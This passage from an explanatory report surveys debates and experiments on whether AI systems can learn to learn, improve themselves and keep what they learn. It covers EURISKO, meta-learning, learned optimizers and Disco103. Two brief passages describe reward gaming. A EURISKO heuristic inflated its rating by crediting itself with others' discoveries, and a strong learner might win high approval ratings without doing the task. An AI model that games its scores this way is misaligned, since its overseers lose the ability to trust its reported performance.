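| coin, coin, empty | 2 | 1 |
| coin, coin, coin | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

The totals match, as they would for any other rule. But suppose that coins and empty boxes never alternate, which removes "empty, coin, empty" and "coin, empty, coin". Over the remaining six arrangements, the neighbor rule finds seven coins and the opposite rule finds five. The neighbor rule does better because its assumption is true in that world. Wolpert and Macready make the general point that how well a method does depends on how well it fits the problems that actually come up.

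People who cite the no free lunch theorem against general intelligence often leave out that its average treats every problem as equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that under this assumption, nothing a learner has seen would be evidence about anything it hasn't seen. According to a later paper by Wolpert, summarized in Finadium's *No Free Lunch” algos*, a researcher who tested several algorithms and picked the worst performer would do as well as one who picked the best. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption absurd for real situations.

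Fewer than one in 1,000 of all strings of a million bits have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short descriptions. An average over all possible data is therefore almost entirely an average over noise, which nobody needs to learn. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it.

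One method can also be far more general than another in a world with patterns. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) with Laplace's rule, an old method for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). It starts at one half, and for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time it will probably be near three quarters within a dozen flips. A specialist rule that always answers 73% has only a brief advantage on that coin, and it is useless for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time, which Laplace's rule handles just as well. On a fair coin, Laplace's rule does only slightly worse than a rule that always answers one half. A person is more general still and would notice the repeating pattern in heads, tails, tails, heads, tails,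 tails, whereas Laplace's rule would only give tails a higher probability.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) shows that every learner fails at some task at which another learner succeeds, a no-free-lunch result that doesn't rely on averages. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, we can build a sequence by always writing down the opposite of its prediction. The program is wrong every time, while a second program that runs the first and reverses its answers is always right. So no perfect learner exists, but the failure in this example comes from a sequence designed around one particular program. Natural data isn't designed that way, though an opponent in a game or a market might try to exploit a learner like this.

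The theorems allow for a learner that is good at nearly everything people want done, as long as what it learned on has something in common with what it does next. The slot-machine networks that trained on linked arms did worse on independent ones because the two kinds of problem shared too little structure. How much structure a kitchen shares with text and computer code is an empirical question that no theorem can settle.

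### Chollet on skill and surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, thinks researchers confuse intelligence with skill. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, which he discusses in the *François Chollet* episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it had. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same level at chess, one after 100 games and the other after 10 million. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition. If the first had a built-in library of openings, the comparison would have to take that into account.

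By this standard, a high score on a familiar task proves little, because developers can raise it with more training data or built-in knowledge. Legg and Hutter's formula, by contrast, scores an agent by its rewards, regardless of how much data or knowledge its designers supplied. Chollet has created puzzles meant to measure efficiency on new problems, most recently the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3. His definition doesn't imply that learning ability fails to carry over, since a system could in principle be efficient at everything.

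Chollet's 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", which also cites the no-free-lunch theorem, argues that intelligence belongs to a whole system of brain, body, environment and culture. Improving the brain alone soon stops helping, just as a factory doesn't produce more if only its conveyor belt speeds up. Chollet writes that a human brain in the body of an octopus might not survive more than a few days, and that children who grow up in the wild don't acquire human language. He adds that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read, and that people with exceptional IQs today don't have exceptional power over their circumstances. He concludes that civilization as a whole will produce superhuman AI, and that no single AI could then produce a better one by itself, any more than a single person could.

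Yudkowsky, replying to these examples for MIRI, argues that the brain's control of the body may be only a starting guess that practice can correct, since people learn to drive cars and fly airplanes, which evolution never prepared them for. A mind may need some experience without needing a lot, and an AI that took three days to get used to an octopus body would be delayed by only those three days. He also argues that geniuses have brains of about the same size and speed as everyone else's, so we can learn little from them about a mind that is a thousand times faster. Chimpanzees are also limited by their surroundings, yet humans went much further.

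Yudkowsky uses games to argue that one mind can outdo a civilization. AlphaGo Zero, a predecessor of AlphaZero, taught itself Go in three days without any human games and became far stronger than the best human players, who had centuries of study to draw on. Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves in an online forum with help from four chess masters. The Kasparov example is weak because the crowd had to agree on one move at a time, whereas researchers can work on thousands of problems at once and share the results.

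AlphaGo Zero is better evidence, and it refutes the idea that no system can get past what people have accumulated. But a computer can simulate everything that matters in Go, so a program can play millions of games and learn for certain who won each one. Chollet's argument is much more plausible for a system acting in a hospital or an economy. *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017), a blog post that sides with those who worry about unpredictable technology, still agrees with Chollet that people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone.

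### What cleverness cannot replace

A learner needs to try things and find out how well they went. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, whoever designs it. If half of a research project's time goes to thinking and half to waiting for experiments, thinking 1,000 times faster makes the whole project slightly less than twice as fast, because the experiments still take just as long.

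In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky considers AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster, and allows that progress might speed up by a factor of only 50. By the same arithmetic, waiting would then take up about 2% of the work. The disagreement is largely about the size of this share. It is surely larger in medicine than in AI research, where it could be small because, as Yudkowsky notes, people in a hurry could choose smaller experiments that finish sooner.

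Rare events cause a different delay. To be 95% sure that a robot drops fewer than one patient in 10,000 lifts, a hospital needs to see about 30,000 lifts without a drop, since a robot that drops one in 10,000 would still get through that many about 5% of the time. At 50 lifts a day, this takes 600 days. Machines can pool their experience, as Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute emphasizes, so 100 robots would need only six days. A simulator could save more time if it modeled the rare accidents correctly, but someone would have to check it against real accidents. More copies don't help with an event like a global financial crisis, which happens to everybody at once.

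There are also goals that nobody knows how to score. Drexler asks what reward would train one system in organic chemistry, ancient Greek and the movements of a tennis-playing robot, and sees no reason to treat these as one task. Silver and colleagues would answer that a single reward is enough if the world is rich enough, as with the pebble collector. But even a single well-chosen goal can be hard to score. It may take decades to learn whether a new way of teaching history makes people better citizens, and by then many other things will have changed.

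When a task has no score, a model that predicts human approval can provide feedback instead. Drexler proposed training such models, and in *reframing superintelligence llms 4 years* he observes that language models now make these predictions. This feedback is fast and inexpensive, so a learner can practice continuously. But the ratings are only as good as the model's understanding, and a strong learner may find ways to get high ratings without doing the task, which is a serious problem for agents that rewrite themselves.

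These difficulties suggest a narrower view that is easier to defend than a flat denial. On this view, learning does extend to new domains, but only where the learner has both enough background knowledge to make sensible first attempts and exact feedback on them. A login page gives exact feedback on every password, but someone guessing ten random lowercase letters faces about 141 trillion possibilities, and each refusal rules out only one. Knowing that people often use names and words makes the search far shorter. AlphaProof had background knowledge from human proofs and exact feedback from its proof checker.

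Even very strong results in mathematics and programming would not refute the narrower view unless they came with gains in work that has no exact score. Its defenders also have to account for people's skill at making vague goals measurable. Engineers can't score "a good website" exactly, but they can test whether each link works and how quickly a page loads. The more of the job such tests cover, the less of it falls outside the boundary.

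### Programs that stopped improving

The remaining argument comes from AM, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford in the 1970s to look for interesting mathematics. It started with about 100 concepts from set theory and some 240 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as looking at extreme cases. AM got from sets to counting, multiplication and divisors, and it arrived at the prime numbers by looking at numbers with extremely few divisors. After that it found less and less of interest. AM could invent new concepts but not new heuristics, and Lenat concluded that the ones it had suited sets, where it started, but were a poor guide to number theory.

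Lenat wrote his next program, EURISKO, to fix this. It stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so they could examine and change each other and themselves. In the terms used earlier, Lenat had put the outer loop inside the program. He won the 1981 US championship of the science fiction game Traveller with fleets EURISKO had designed, and won again in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules. But he had reviewed the program's results each morning and steered it toward the promising ones, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%. In one failure, a heuristic earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of those credited with other heuristics' discoveries.

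EURISKO also stopped making progress. In a 1983 paper with John Seely Brown, Lenat explained that AM had worked because it made small changes to short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. Because Lisp is close to mathematical notation, a small change to one mathematical definition often produces another meaningful one. Heuristics were longer and expressed something other than mathematics, so small changes to their code usually produced nonsense. Lenat had to devise a better notation for them by hand, so a person was still doing the most important part of the improvement. He came to think that programs needed far more knowledge before they could learn much by themselves, and in 1984 he began Cyc, a project to enter common sense into a computer one fact at a time.

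After decades of such disappointments, many researchers came to dismiss the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit as the "bootstrap fallacy". According to Hall's 2007 analysis, their main argument, apart from the failures, is that any learner needs an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some conclusions over others. A stronger bias makes learning faster but narrower, and makes the learner more likely to get stuck on a solution that no small change can improve, so a learner is either too slow to be useful or too narrow to be general.

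Hall ultimately rejects the bootstrap fallacy as a claim about all possible machines. Evolution also searches for improvements and builds on the ones it finds, which gives it an ever larger space to search. By AM's example, it should have stalled at single-celled life. Individual scientists do get stuck with a wrong bias, but the scientific community contains people with many different biases, and eventually somebody's fits the problem. Hall sees no upper limit to what science can learn. He concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible but would take a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists, so it would begin later and go more slowly than others feared. One of his reasons was that he expected early human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but writing code was one of the first things that language models did well.

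Chollet thinks science supports the opposite conclusion. He argues that scientists have long used their discoveries to build better research tools, yet progress has been only linear because each advance makes the next one harder and researchers have to specialize more and more. In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky largely accepts this description of recent science but blames bureaucracy. He also points to the world economy, which has grown exponentially by reinvesting its own output.

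Whether self-improvement "die[s] out or blow[s] up", as Yudkowsky puts it in *New report*, depends on how many further improvements each improvement makes possible. If each leads to 0.8 more on average, a single improvement produces an average of five in all, counting itself, before the process stops. If each leads to 1.1, the process can keep growing. AM and EURISKO evidently averaged less than one. But they had only a few hundred rules to work with, whereas a language model starts with much of the background knowledge that Lenat thought was missing, so their failure is weak evidence about current systems. Lenat's explanation of the failure still suggests checking whether a system keeps finding useful changes after its developers stop setting up the conditions for them.

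### Where the two sides predict different results

Part of the dispute is about words, such as whether "intelligence" refers to one ability or many. But the two sides would also bet differently on the outcome of several tests:

- A model gets better at learning familiar kinds of tasks. If the ability is general, it should also learn faster on tasks unlike anything in its training. If the ability depends on a match between learner and task, the gain should shrink as the tasks become stranger.
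- A model works on one task after another for months. If learning ability brings the rest with it, better learners should increasingly keep and combine what they pick up. If memory is a separate component, they will go on losing it until engineers add something new.
- An agent enters a software environment with unknown rules. Those who expect planning to follow from learning should expect it to work out the rules and plan ahead with about as few actions as a person needs. Their critics should expect this only after training on similar environments.
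- Developers put a model that learns very well from text and code in charge of a robot. Either it needs much less physical practice than earlier models did, or it needs nearly as much because nothing it has read can replace the experience.
- A system trains on problems with exact scores, such as proofs and programs. A general learner should also improve at work that nobody can score exactly. On the narrower view, the gap between the two kinds of work should stay wide.
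- A system improves itself, and researchers then give the old and new versions the same starting system and the same budget for improving it. If gains in learning feed back into learning, the new version should produce the better result, and this should happen again in later rounds. If the critics are right, its advantage should soon disappear, as it did for EURISKO, unless people keep supplying new ideas, data or tests.

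## How far current systems have learned how to learn

Both sides of the dispute expect a trained system to learn familiar kinds of tasks quickly, but they disagree about unfamiliar ones. The most useful experiments therefore test a learned learning procedure outside the tasks that produced it. Researchers have put such procedures in the memory of a network with frozen weights, in a language model's handling of its prompt, and in a separate rule that adjusts another network's weights. All three approaches work, and on many tasks the learned procedures match or beat expert-written ones, but the advantage often shrinks or disappears when the conditions change.

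### Frozen networks that learn by trial and error

Wang and colleagues' slot-machine network kept learning after they froze its weights. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) presented the same idea in the same month and tested it on harder problems. Its recurrent network gets several attempts at each task, such as two runs through one maze. The network's inputs include its last action, its last reward and a signal that an attempt has ended. Its memory carries over between attempts and resets only when it gets a new maze. The outer loop is an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm that maximizes the total reward over all the attempts, so the network can earn more by exploring on the first attempt and using what it finds on the second.

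Duan and colleagues compared the network with methods that experts had designed for slot machines and for small random worlds with ten states and five actions. These are the average total rewards:

| Problem | Random choices | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Random world, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
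| Random world, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1,973.9 | 1,913.7 |

RL² did best when it had few episodes. Ten episodes are too few to find out where every action leads, and the network had probably learned to settle early for a good option. With more episodes, the hand-designed methods overtook it. On the slot machines, the same network matched the Gittins index after Duan and colleagues trained it to imitate that method, so the obstacle was the outer loop's failure to find a procedure that the network was able to run.

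The network was trained on 1,000 small mazes, with two attempts at each, and tested on 1,000 new ones. Its best version reached the target in 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second, and it succeeded more than 99% of the time. In mazes almost twice as wide, a size it had never trained on, it still found the target about 97% of the time, and its path shortened from 180 steps on the first attempt to 152 on the second. But the second path was at least as short as the first in only 71% of the large mazes, compared with 92% of the small ones. Further attempts didn't help in mazes of either size. Training had never included a third attempt, so nothing had rewarded the network for learning from the second. Sometimes it also forgot where the target was and started exploring again.

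Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, found a way to train such a network without rewarding it at all:

1. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on each of many tasks and save the whole record, including the clumsy beginning.
2. Train a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to predict the next action from a long stretch of the record before it.
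3. Freeze the transformer and let it act in a new task, with its own actions and rewards as the record.

The actions in these records get better over time, so the best guess about the next action is one slightly better than those before it. A transformer that continues its own record by making such guesses therefore improves. This works only if the stretch of record it sees is long enough to show improvement. In one test, the transformer needed to see two to four episodes to learn a near-optimal procedure. In most settings, a version trained only on records of expert play didn't learn, presumably because those records show no improvement.

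In one task, an agent in a dark room must find an invisible key and then an invisible door. The room has 81 squares, so there are 81 × 81 = 6,561 combinations of key and door positions. A transformer was trained to imitate another learning algorithm, using records that covered fewer than 2,000 of these combinations. It came close to the best possible score on combinations that were mostly new to it. It also needed less experience than the algorithm it imitated, although that algorithm did slightly better in the end.

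Laskin and colleagues also trained networks on ten-armed slot machines whose odd-numbered arms were the good ones 95% of the time, then tested them on machines that favored the even-numbered arms just as strongly. Their transformer did nearly as well as UCB, the general-purpose method it had been trained to imitate, while an RL² network did badly. This is probably because an outer loop that maximizes reward teaches a network to neglect the even arms, which earns more reward during training. The transformer was less likely to learn this bias because its generality in this test came from UCB, a human-written algorithm with no such preference.

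### Learning from a prompt

Language models acquired an inner loop that nobody set up. OpenAI trained GPT-3, introduced in 2020, to predict the next piece of ordinary text, and the model could then pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt. *Nested Learning* (2025), following the GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues, defines in-context learning as a model's use of what it learned in training to work out and perform a new task from its input alone.

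Training on text can teach a model to learn from patterns in its input because much text consists of small tasks. Suppose a web page lists countries and their capitals. After three lines, a model that has worked out the pattern will predict the fourth better than one that hasn't, so training strengthens whatever helps the model find patterns within a page. *In-Context Iterative Policy Improvement for Dynamic Manipulation* (2025) distinguishes this route, which depends on the statistics of ordinary text, from deliberate training on inputs that contain many examples of a task.

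The weights don't change while the model reads a prompt, so the model keeps nothing from the prompt once it is gone. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares this to long-term memory loss.

How could a network with fixed weights learn anything from examples? One answer is that it carries out gradient descent, the standard method for training networks, on the examples in its input. Suppose the hidden rule is to double a number, and the prompt contains two examples, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4. Gradient descent starts with a multiplier w of 0 and repeatedly moves it in the direction that reduces the error on the examples. With a step size of 0.1, each update is:

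new w = w + 0.1 × [(2 − w) × 1 + (4 − 2w) × 2]

This gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, halving the distance to the right answer, 2, each time. For an input of 3, the predictions are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching the correct output of 6.

A transformer can make the same predictions without storing w in its weights. Its attention layers compare the question with each example and add up the examples' answers, giving more weight to those that match better. The first prediction above, 0.1 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 3, is such a sum. It weights each answer (2 or 4) in proportion to the product of the new number and the example's number.

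*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2023) showed that a simplified attention layer can carry out one step of gradient descent, and a stack of layers can carry out several. Small transformers trained on simple regression problems ended up working in nearly the same way as ones constructed by hand to do this. This shows that transformers can run a learning algorithm on their input and that training can find it. It is much weaker evidence about what a large language model does with a prompt in English.

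### Recognizing a task or learning it

The rival explanation is that a language model already knows many tasks, and the examples in a prompt only indicate which one the user wants, without teaching it anything new. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (October 2026) describes the theory behind this view, in which the model acts as if it held a probability for each task from its training, and each example raises the probability of the tasks that fit.

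Some experiments favor this explanation. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones, and the models still classified text almost as well. The models can't have learned the task from those labels. The examples apparently indicated the kind of text and the kind of answer involved, and the models relied on their earlier training for the rest.

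How models use the examples in a prompt depends on their size. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews were labeled negative. Small models mostly ignored the reversal, while large ones followed the examples even though they contradicted what the models had learned in training about the meaning of "negative". This is hard to explain if large models only use examples to recognize a familiar task.

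Small transformers allow a cleaner test because researchers know exactly what the models were trained on. Suppose a model trained only on the rules "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3" is given examples of "multiply by 2.4". If it can learn a new rule from the examples, it will settle on 2.4. If it only recognizes rules from its training, it will settle on 3, the closer fit, and further examples will only increase its confidence in that wrong answer.

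Raventós and colleagues (2023) ran a larger version of this test in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. They trained transformers on regression problems and varied the number of different rules in the training. With few rules, the transformers behaved like the recognizer and failed on new rules. Above a threshold, they behaved like ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for rules not seen in training. They generalized because they departed from the best strategy for the training problems, which is to work out which of the known rules applies.

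Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, found a similar progression with tasks such as image classification. Researchers can make any number of tasks from one set of images by scrambling the pixels and shuffling the labels differently for each task. A transformer trained on few such tasks memorizes them. Trained on more, it begins to use the examples to identify which task it is facing, but it still can't do new ones. Trained on even more, it learns tasks it has never seen. The change to general learning also depended on details of the training and on how much the network could hold in memory while it learned, because a network with too little memory can't learn much, however many tasks it has practiced on.

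Kirsch also explains why we can learn little about general learning from most meta-learning research. A "few-shot" learner adapts very fast to tasks like those it trained on, whereas general-purpose algorithms written by people work on almost any dataset. A learned procedure can't replace those algorithms entirely until it works on as wide a range of datasets, and a high score on tasks like its training tasks is no evidence that it does.

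These experiments suggest that the dispute is partly about words. Choosing between two candidate rules is recognition, but finding the right multiplier among all possible ones takes the same work as learning it from scratch, so it makes little difference whether people call that recognition or learning. The width of the range of candidates matters more. Nobody can list the tasks in a large language model's training data, so invented or reversed tasks are more informative than familiar ones.

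A narrow range would also limit a model less than it might seem. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* examines how a model could reach a task to which its training gave no probability, by breaking it into subtasks that it knows. A model that had never seen anyone plan a wedding on a ship might still have seen menus, guest lists and sailing schedules. But errors add up over a long plan. If each step goes right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, a plan of 50 independent steps succeeds only about 61% of the time. On this account, doing unfamiliar things depends on planning as well as learning, which fits the critics' view that learning ability is not enough without other abilities.

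In-context learning can also improve itself to some extent. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* gave models a series of related tasks in one prompt, including regression problems and two-armed slot machines. The models learned later tasks better because the earlier ones had changed what they expected, and their way of learning changed too. This meets Thrun and Pratt's definition of learning to learn, with learning within and across tasks both happening in a single prompt. It is modest evidence for self-improvement, because the gain came from finding out what the tasks had in common and would be lost without the prompt.

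### Learned optimizers

Some learned procedures do change weights. When people train a neural network, a calculation called the gradient gives the direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and an optimizer sets how far to move it. Most researchers use a hand-designed optimizer, such as Adam or its variant AdamW, and must tune settings like the step size for each new problem.

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) replaced the optimizer with neural networks. For each block of weights, one network receives summary information such as the recent gradients, the current error and how far training has progressed. It outputs the weights of a tiny second network, which sets the change to each weight in the block. The second network has to be tiny because it runs for every weight at every step, and a slow optimizer could perform worse than a simple one that takes more steps in the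 same time.

The outer loop tries slightly altered versions of the optimizer, uses them to train networks from start to finish, and moves toward the versions that reach the lowest final error. The practice tasks included training image classifiers, language models and other learned optimizers. The process took about four weeks and used about 4,000 months of computing time on Google's AI chips, equivalent to running one chip for more than 300 years.

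On a test set of 83 tasks, VeLO trained every network faster than Adam with a tuned step size. It was more than four times as fast on about half of them, and more than sixteen times as fast on 14%. Without any tuning, it also usually beat a strong relative of Adam that had been given 1,000 tuning trials on each problem. But these were small networks similar to the ones VeLO was trained on. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) found that VeLO was no faster than its competitors on an independent set of benchmarks. It also found that VeLO needed some tuning, because users have to specify the number of training steps in advance and the choice of number affected the results.

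The optimizers of 2026 generalize much better from far less practice. *Celo2* (February 2026) describes one that trained only on small image tasks. It was then used on ImageNet, a large image collection, in a task about 30,000 times larger than any it had practiced on and a run 25 times longer. It reached VeLO's final error in about half as many steps, even though VeLO's training had included ImageNet. It also roughly matched well-tuned AdamW in training agents to play Atari games, where VeLO got stuck at a much lower score.

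*Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (July 2026), the newest of these results, improves on Celo2's training. The outer loop used four simple vision tasks and a network with a single layer of 32 units. The resulting optimizer beat well-tuned AdamW on all the larger image and language tasks. It also beat Muon, a strong, newer hand-designed optimizer, on two sizes of language model, but Muon was still better on the largest test, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. The transfer is impressive, but models of that size are small by the standards of the leading laboratories.

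This seems to contradict Raventós and Kirsch, whose networks became general by practicing on more tasks, because VeLO had a vast range of practice tasks and its successors had only a handful. Part of the explanation may be how much structure people build in. Kirsch places learned procedures on a spectrum, from plain networks that must discover everything from their training tasks to methods that keep parts of hand-designed algorithms, such as the gradient, and learn only the rest. A procedure with more built-in structure has less to get wrong on a new problem. Learned optimizers are near the more structured end, so they work on a wide range of problems partly because gradient descent does.

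### A reinforcement learning rule that a machine found

An optimizer still needs someone to define the error it reduces. Defining it is a large part of the problem in reinforcement learning, because a reward doesn't show what the agent should have done. In the rules that Oh, Farquhar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, this definition is learned too.

*disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) describes a learning rule that is itself learned. Each agent chooses actions and makes predictions, some of which have no assigned meaning. The rule is a neural network that reads a stretch of the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, then outputs targets for how likely each action should have been and what the agent should have predicted. The agent updates its weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets, and an outer loop adjusts the rule to bring the agents more reward. The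 rule starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. By the end, some of the predictions with no assigned meaning signalled upcoming large rewards.

According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, the first rule, Disco57, scored 13.86 on the Atari games it came from. This is the average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where a human player gets 1. Both rules also did well in environments they did not come from:

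- On ProcGen, a set of games whose levels change every time, Disco57 beat all the published methods in the comparison.
- In the dungeon game NetHack, it reached third place on the leaderboard of a 2021 competition, without any of the special rewards or subtasks that designers often add for that game.
- Disco103, which came from 103 environments, reached human level in the survival game Crafter.
- Disco103 also came close to the record of MuZero, a program that searches through future moves, in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

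Disco103 transfers far better than an earlier rule by some of the same researchers. Oh and colleagues trained the earlier rule on toy environments in 2020, and it carried over to Atari with scores they described only as "non-trivial". Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's chip cores. People still designed the agents' networks, and the strongest results are for games with a fixed list of actions, not for robots.

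### Independent tests of the rule

Researchers outside Google DeepMind have tested Disco103, the learning rule the company released, in conditions its makers did not choose. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, September 2026) reports one such audit. In a simple ball-catching game, Luo multiplied all the rewards by factors from one thousandth to one thousand, and the rule worked across the whole range. Disco103 keeps a running memory throughout an agent's training, so it can adapt to that agent. When Luo erased this memory after every update, the rule no longer worked with the smallest rewards.

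Results were weaker when the task changed. When Luo reversed the controls in the ball-catching game, agents trained with Disco103 recovered much better than agents trained with DQN, a hand-designed method from DeepMind's early Atari work. But the DQN agents had a larger store of past experience, most of it from before the reversal. When both stores were the same size, DQN did slightly better. Disco103 was also no better at finding rare rewards. In an exploration test that gets harder with depth, it failed beyond the same depth as DQN and another old method.

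In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (November 2026), Luo and Li used Disco103 to train an agent whose partner was also learning, and compared it with MAPPO, a standard method for teams. In a short navigation task, teams with a Disco103 agent improved by about 1.07 points. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with the untrained version of its partner, the team scored 0.12 points lower than before training, so the partner's learning had hidden the agent's lack of progress. In the cooking game Overcooked, Disco103 agents did better than MAPPO agents with unfamiliar partners, scoring 10.0 compared with 3.0. MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with their usual partners, but they had settled into rigid habits and kept colliding with unfamiliar ones.

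Language models can now write learning rules as well. In *RLDISCOVER* (October 2026), they revised reinforcement learning algorithms over many rounds. On 17 simulated control tasks, the resulting algorithms beat SAC, a standard hand-designed method, by a median of about 40%. The gains varied widely. The score of a simulated running cheetah more than doubled, while that of a four-legged walker called Ant rose by only 1.4%, much less than the variation between runs.

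Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, from November, combined a new test of Disco103 with an attempt to produce training environments without limit. Clune had named the supply of environments as the hardest part of making AI that produces AI. Gaspard let random neural networks serve as games: one decides how the state changes after each action, and others decide the reward. Most random games are useless for this purpose, so Gaspard kept sixteen in which an ordinary learner could beat simple patterns of actions. A learning rule, also called GREMLIN, then trained on these games alone. Gaspard froze it and used it to teach new agents six games that people had designed. These are their average scores, where higher is better:

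| Game | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

Disco103 lost to DQN on four of the six games, and its lead in Seaquest is small compared with the variation between runs. The last four of the six are Atari games, which were among the environments used to discover Disco103. But Gaspard's agents were small networks that read the game console's memory instead of the screen, and they trained for 4 million decisions, far fewer than the agents in the *Nature* paper. The results show that a rule that is excellent for large agents and long training can be mediocre for small agents, even in games used to discover it, but they don't refute the published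 scores.

GREMLIN beat the untrained rule on all six human-designed games, although it had never encountered one in training. On four random games that it hadn't trained on, it closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. On the human-designed games, it did worse than DQN every time. Its short training may be one reason. Gaspard also suspects the training games, which last only 128 steps and give a reward at every step. In Acrobot, by contrast, an agent has to swing back and forth to build up momentum, and it loses a point at every step until it reaches the goal. GREMLIN had trained only on games with constant feedback, so it had little training in teaching agents to pursue delayed rewards.

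## Whether systems keep what they learn

A system can learn quickly and still forget everything by the next day. Frozen networks lose what they learned when their memory resets, and language models lose what they learned in a conversation when it ends. Forgetting matters most when one skill builds on another. Suppose a bookkeeper must learn how a firm records its sales, then which entries tend to be wrong, then what causes the errors. If the bookkeeper needed a day for each part and forgot everything overnight, they would never reach the second part. Learning twice as fast would let them finish the second part each day, but they would still never reach the third.

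Anything a system keeps has to be stored somewhere. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark from October, describes each step of lasting learning like this:

(θ′, s′) = U(θ, s, e)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for what its harness (the software around the model) has stored, such as notes, and e for the new experience. U is the learning procedure, which turns the old weights and notes into new ones. A system can keep a lesson by changing its weights, its notes or both. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of learning from extra computation, such as answering a question many times and taking the most common answer. Extra computation can improve the answer, but the system usually keeps nothing from it for the next question.

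### Why new learning destroys old learning

A network could predict café bills by adding two weights, one for the price of a coffee and one for the price of a cake. Both weights start at zero, and the network first trains on bills for one coffee and one cake, which total $6. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, so they settle at $3 each. The network then trains on $4 bills for a coffee alone. The coffee weight rises to $4 and the cake weight stays at $3, so the network now predicts $7 for a coffee and a cake instead of the $6 it had correctly learned.

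The network could have fit both sets of bills, since prices of $4 for coffee and $2 for cake work for all of them. But nothing in the second round of training kept it correct on the old bills. If the trainer had kept mixing them in, the weights would have moved to 4 and 2.

Researchers have studied this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since 1989. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 article in Transformer, reports that large language models have it too, with some evidence that bigger ones forget more. Developers can mix old data with new, as in the café, but this gets expensive when the old data is most of the internet. They can also freeze the model and train a small set of extra weights on top of it. According to the article, this works for small changes, like sticky notes in a cookbook, but not for teaching the model a very different subject.

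### Whether notes can replace memory

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, made the best-known argument that AI systems' inability to keep what they learn is a main obstacle to human-level AI. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with the podcast. They were decent at editing transcripts and picking clips, but they never improved the way his human editors did. When he wrote an essay with a model, it began to make good suggestions after about four paragraphs, but it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended.

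Patel compares written instructions to teaching the saxophone through notes. A student tries once, and when she makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. However good the notes become, no student will play well on the first try.

AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied in his newsletter, Interconnects, that this is a problem of building better systems around the models. People rarely give a model the full background of their work. Everything on Interconnects came to about 500,000 tokens (pieces of text) by an OpenAI model's estimate, and some models could already read that much at once. Lambert expected that longer contexts, memory features and better retrieval (looking up stored material when needed) would produce something indistinguishable from continual learning. He predicted better context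 management in 2026 and something that felt like rapid adaptation in 2027.

The saxophone example somewhat understates how useful notes can be, because the students have never played. A language model starts with a lot of general skill, so its notes only need to supply what is particular to the job. Patel's other example is harder to answer, because whoever writes a summary has to guess what will matter later. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes undid an improvement he had worked out with it because the summary of their session left out the reason for the change.

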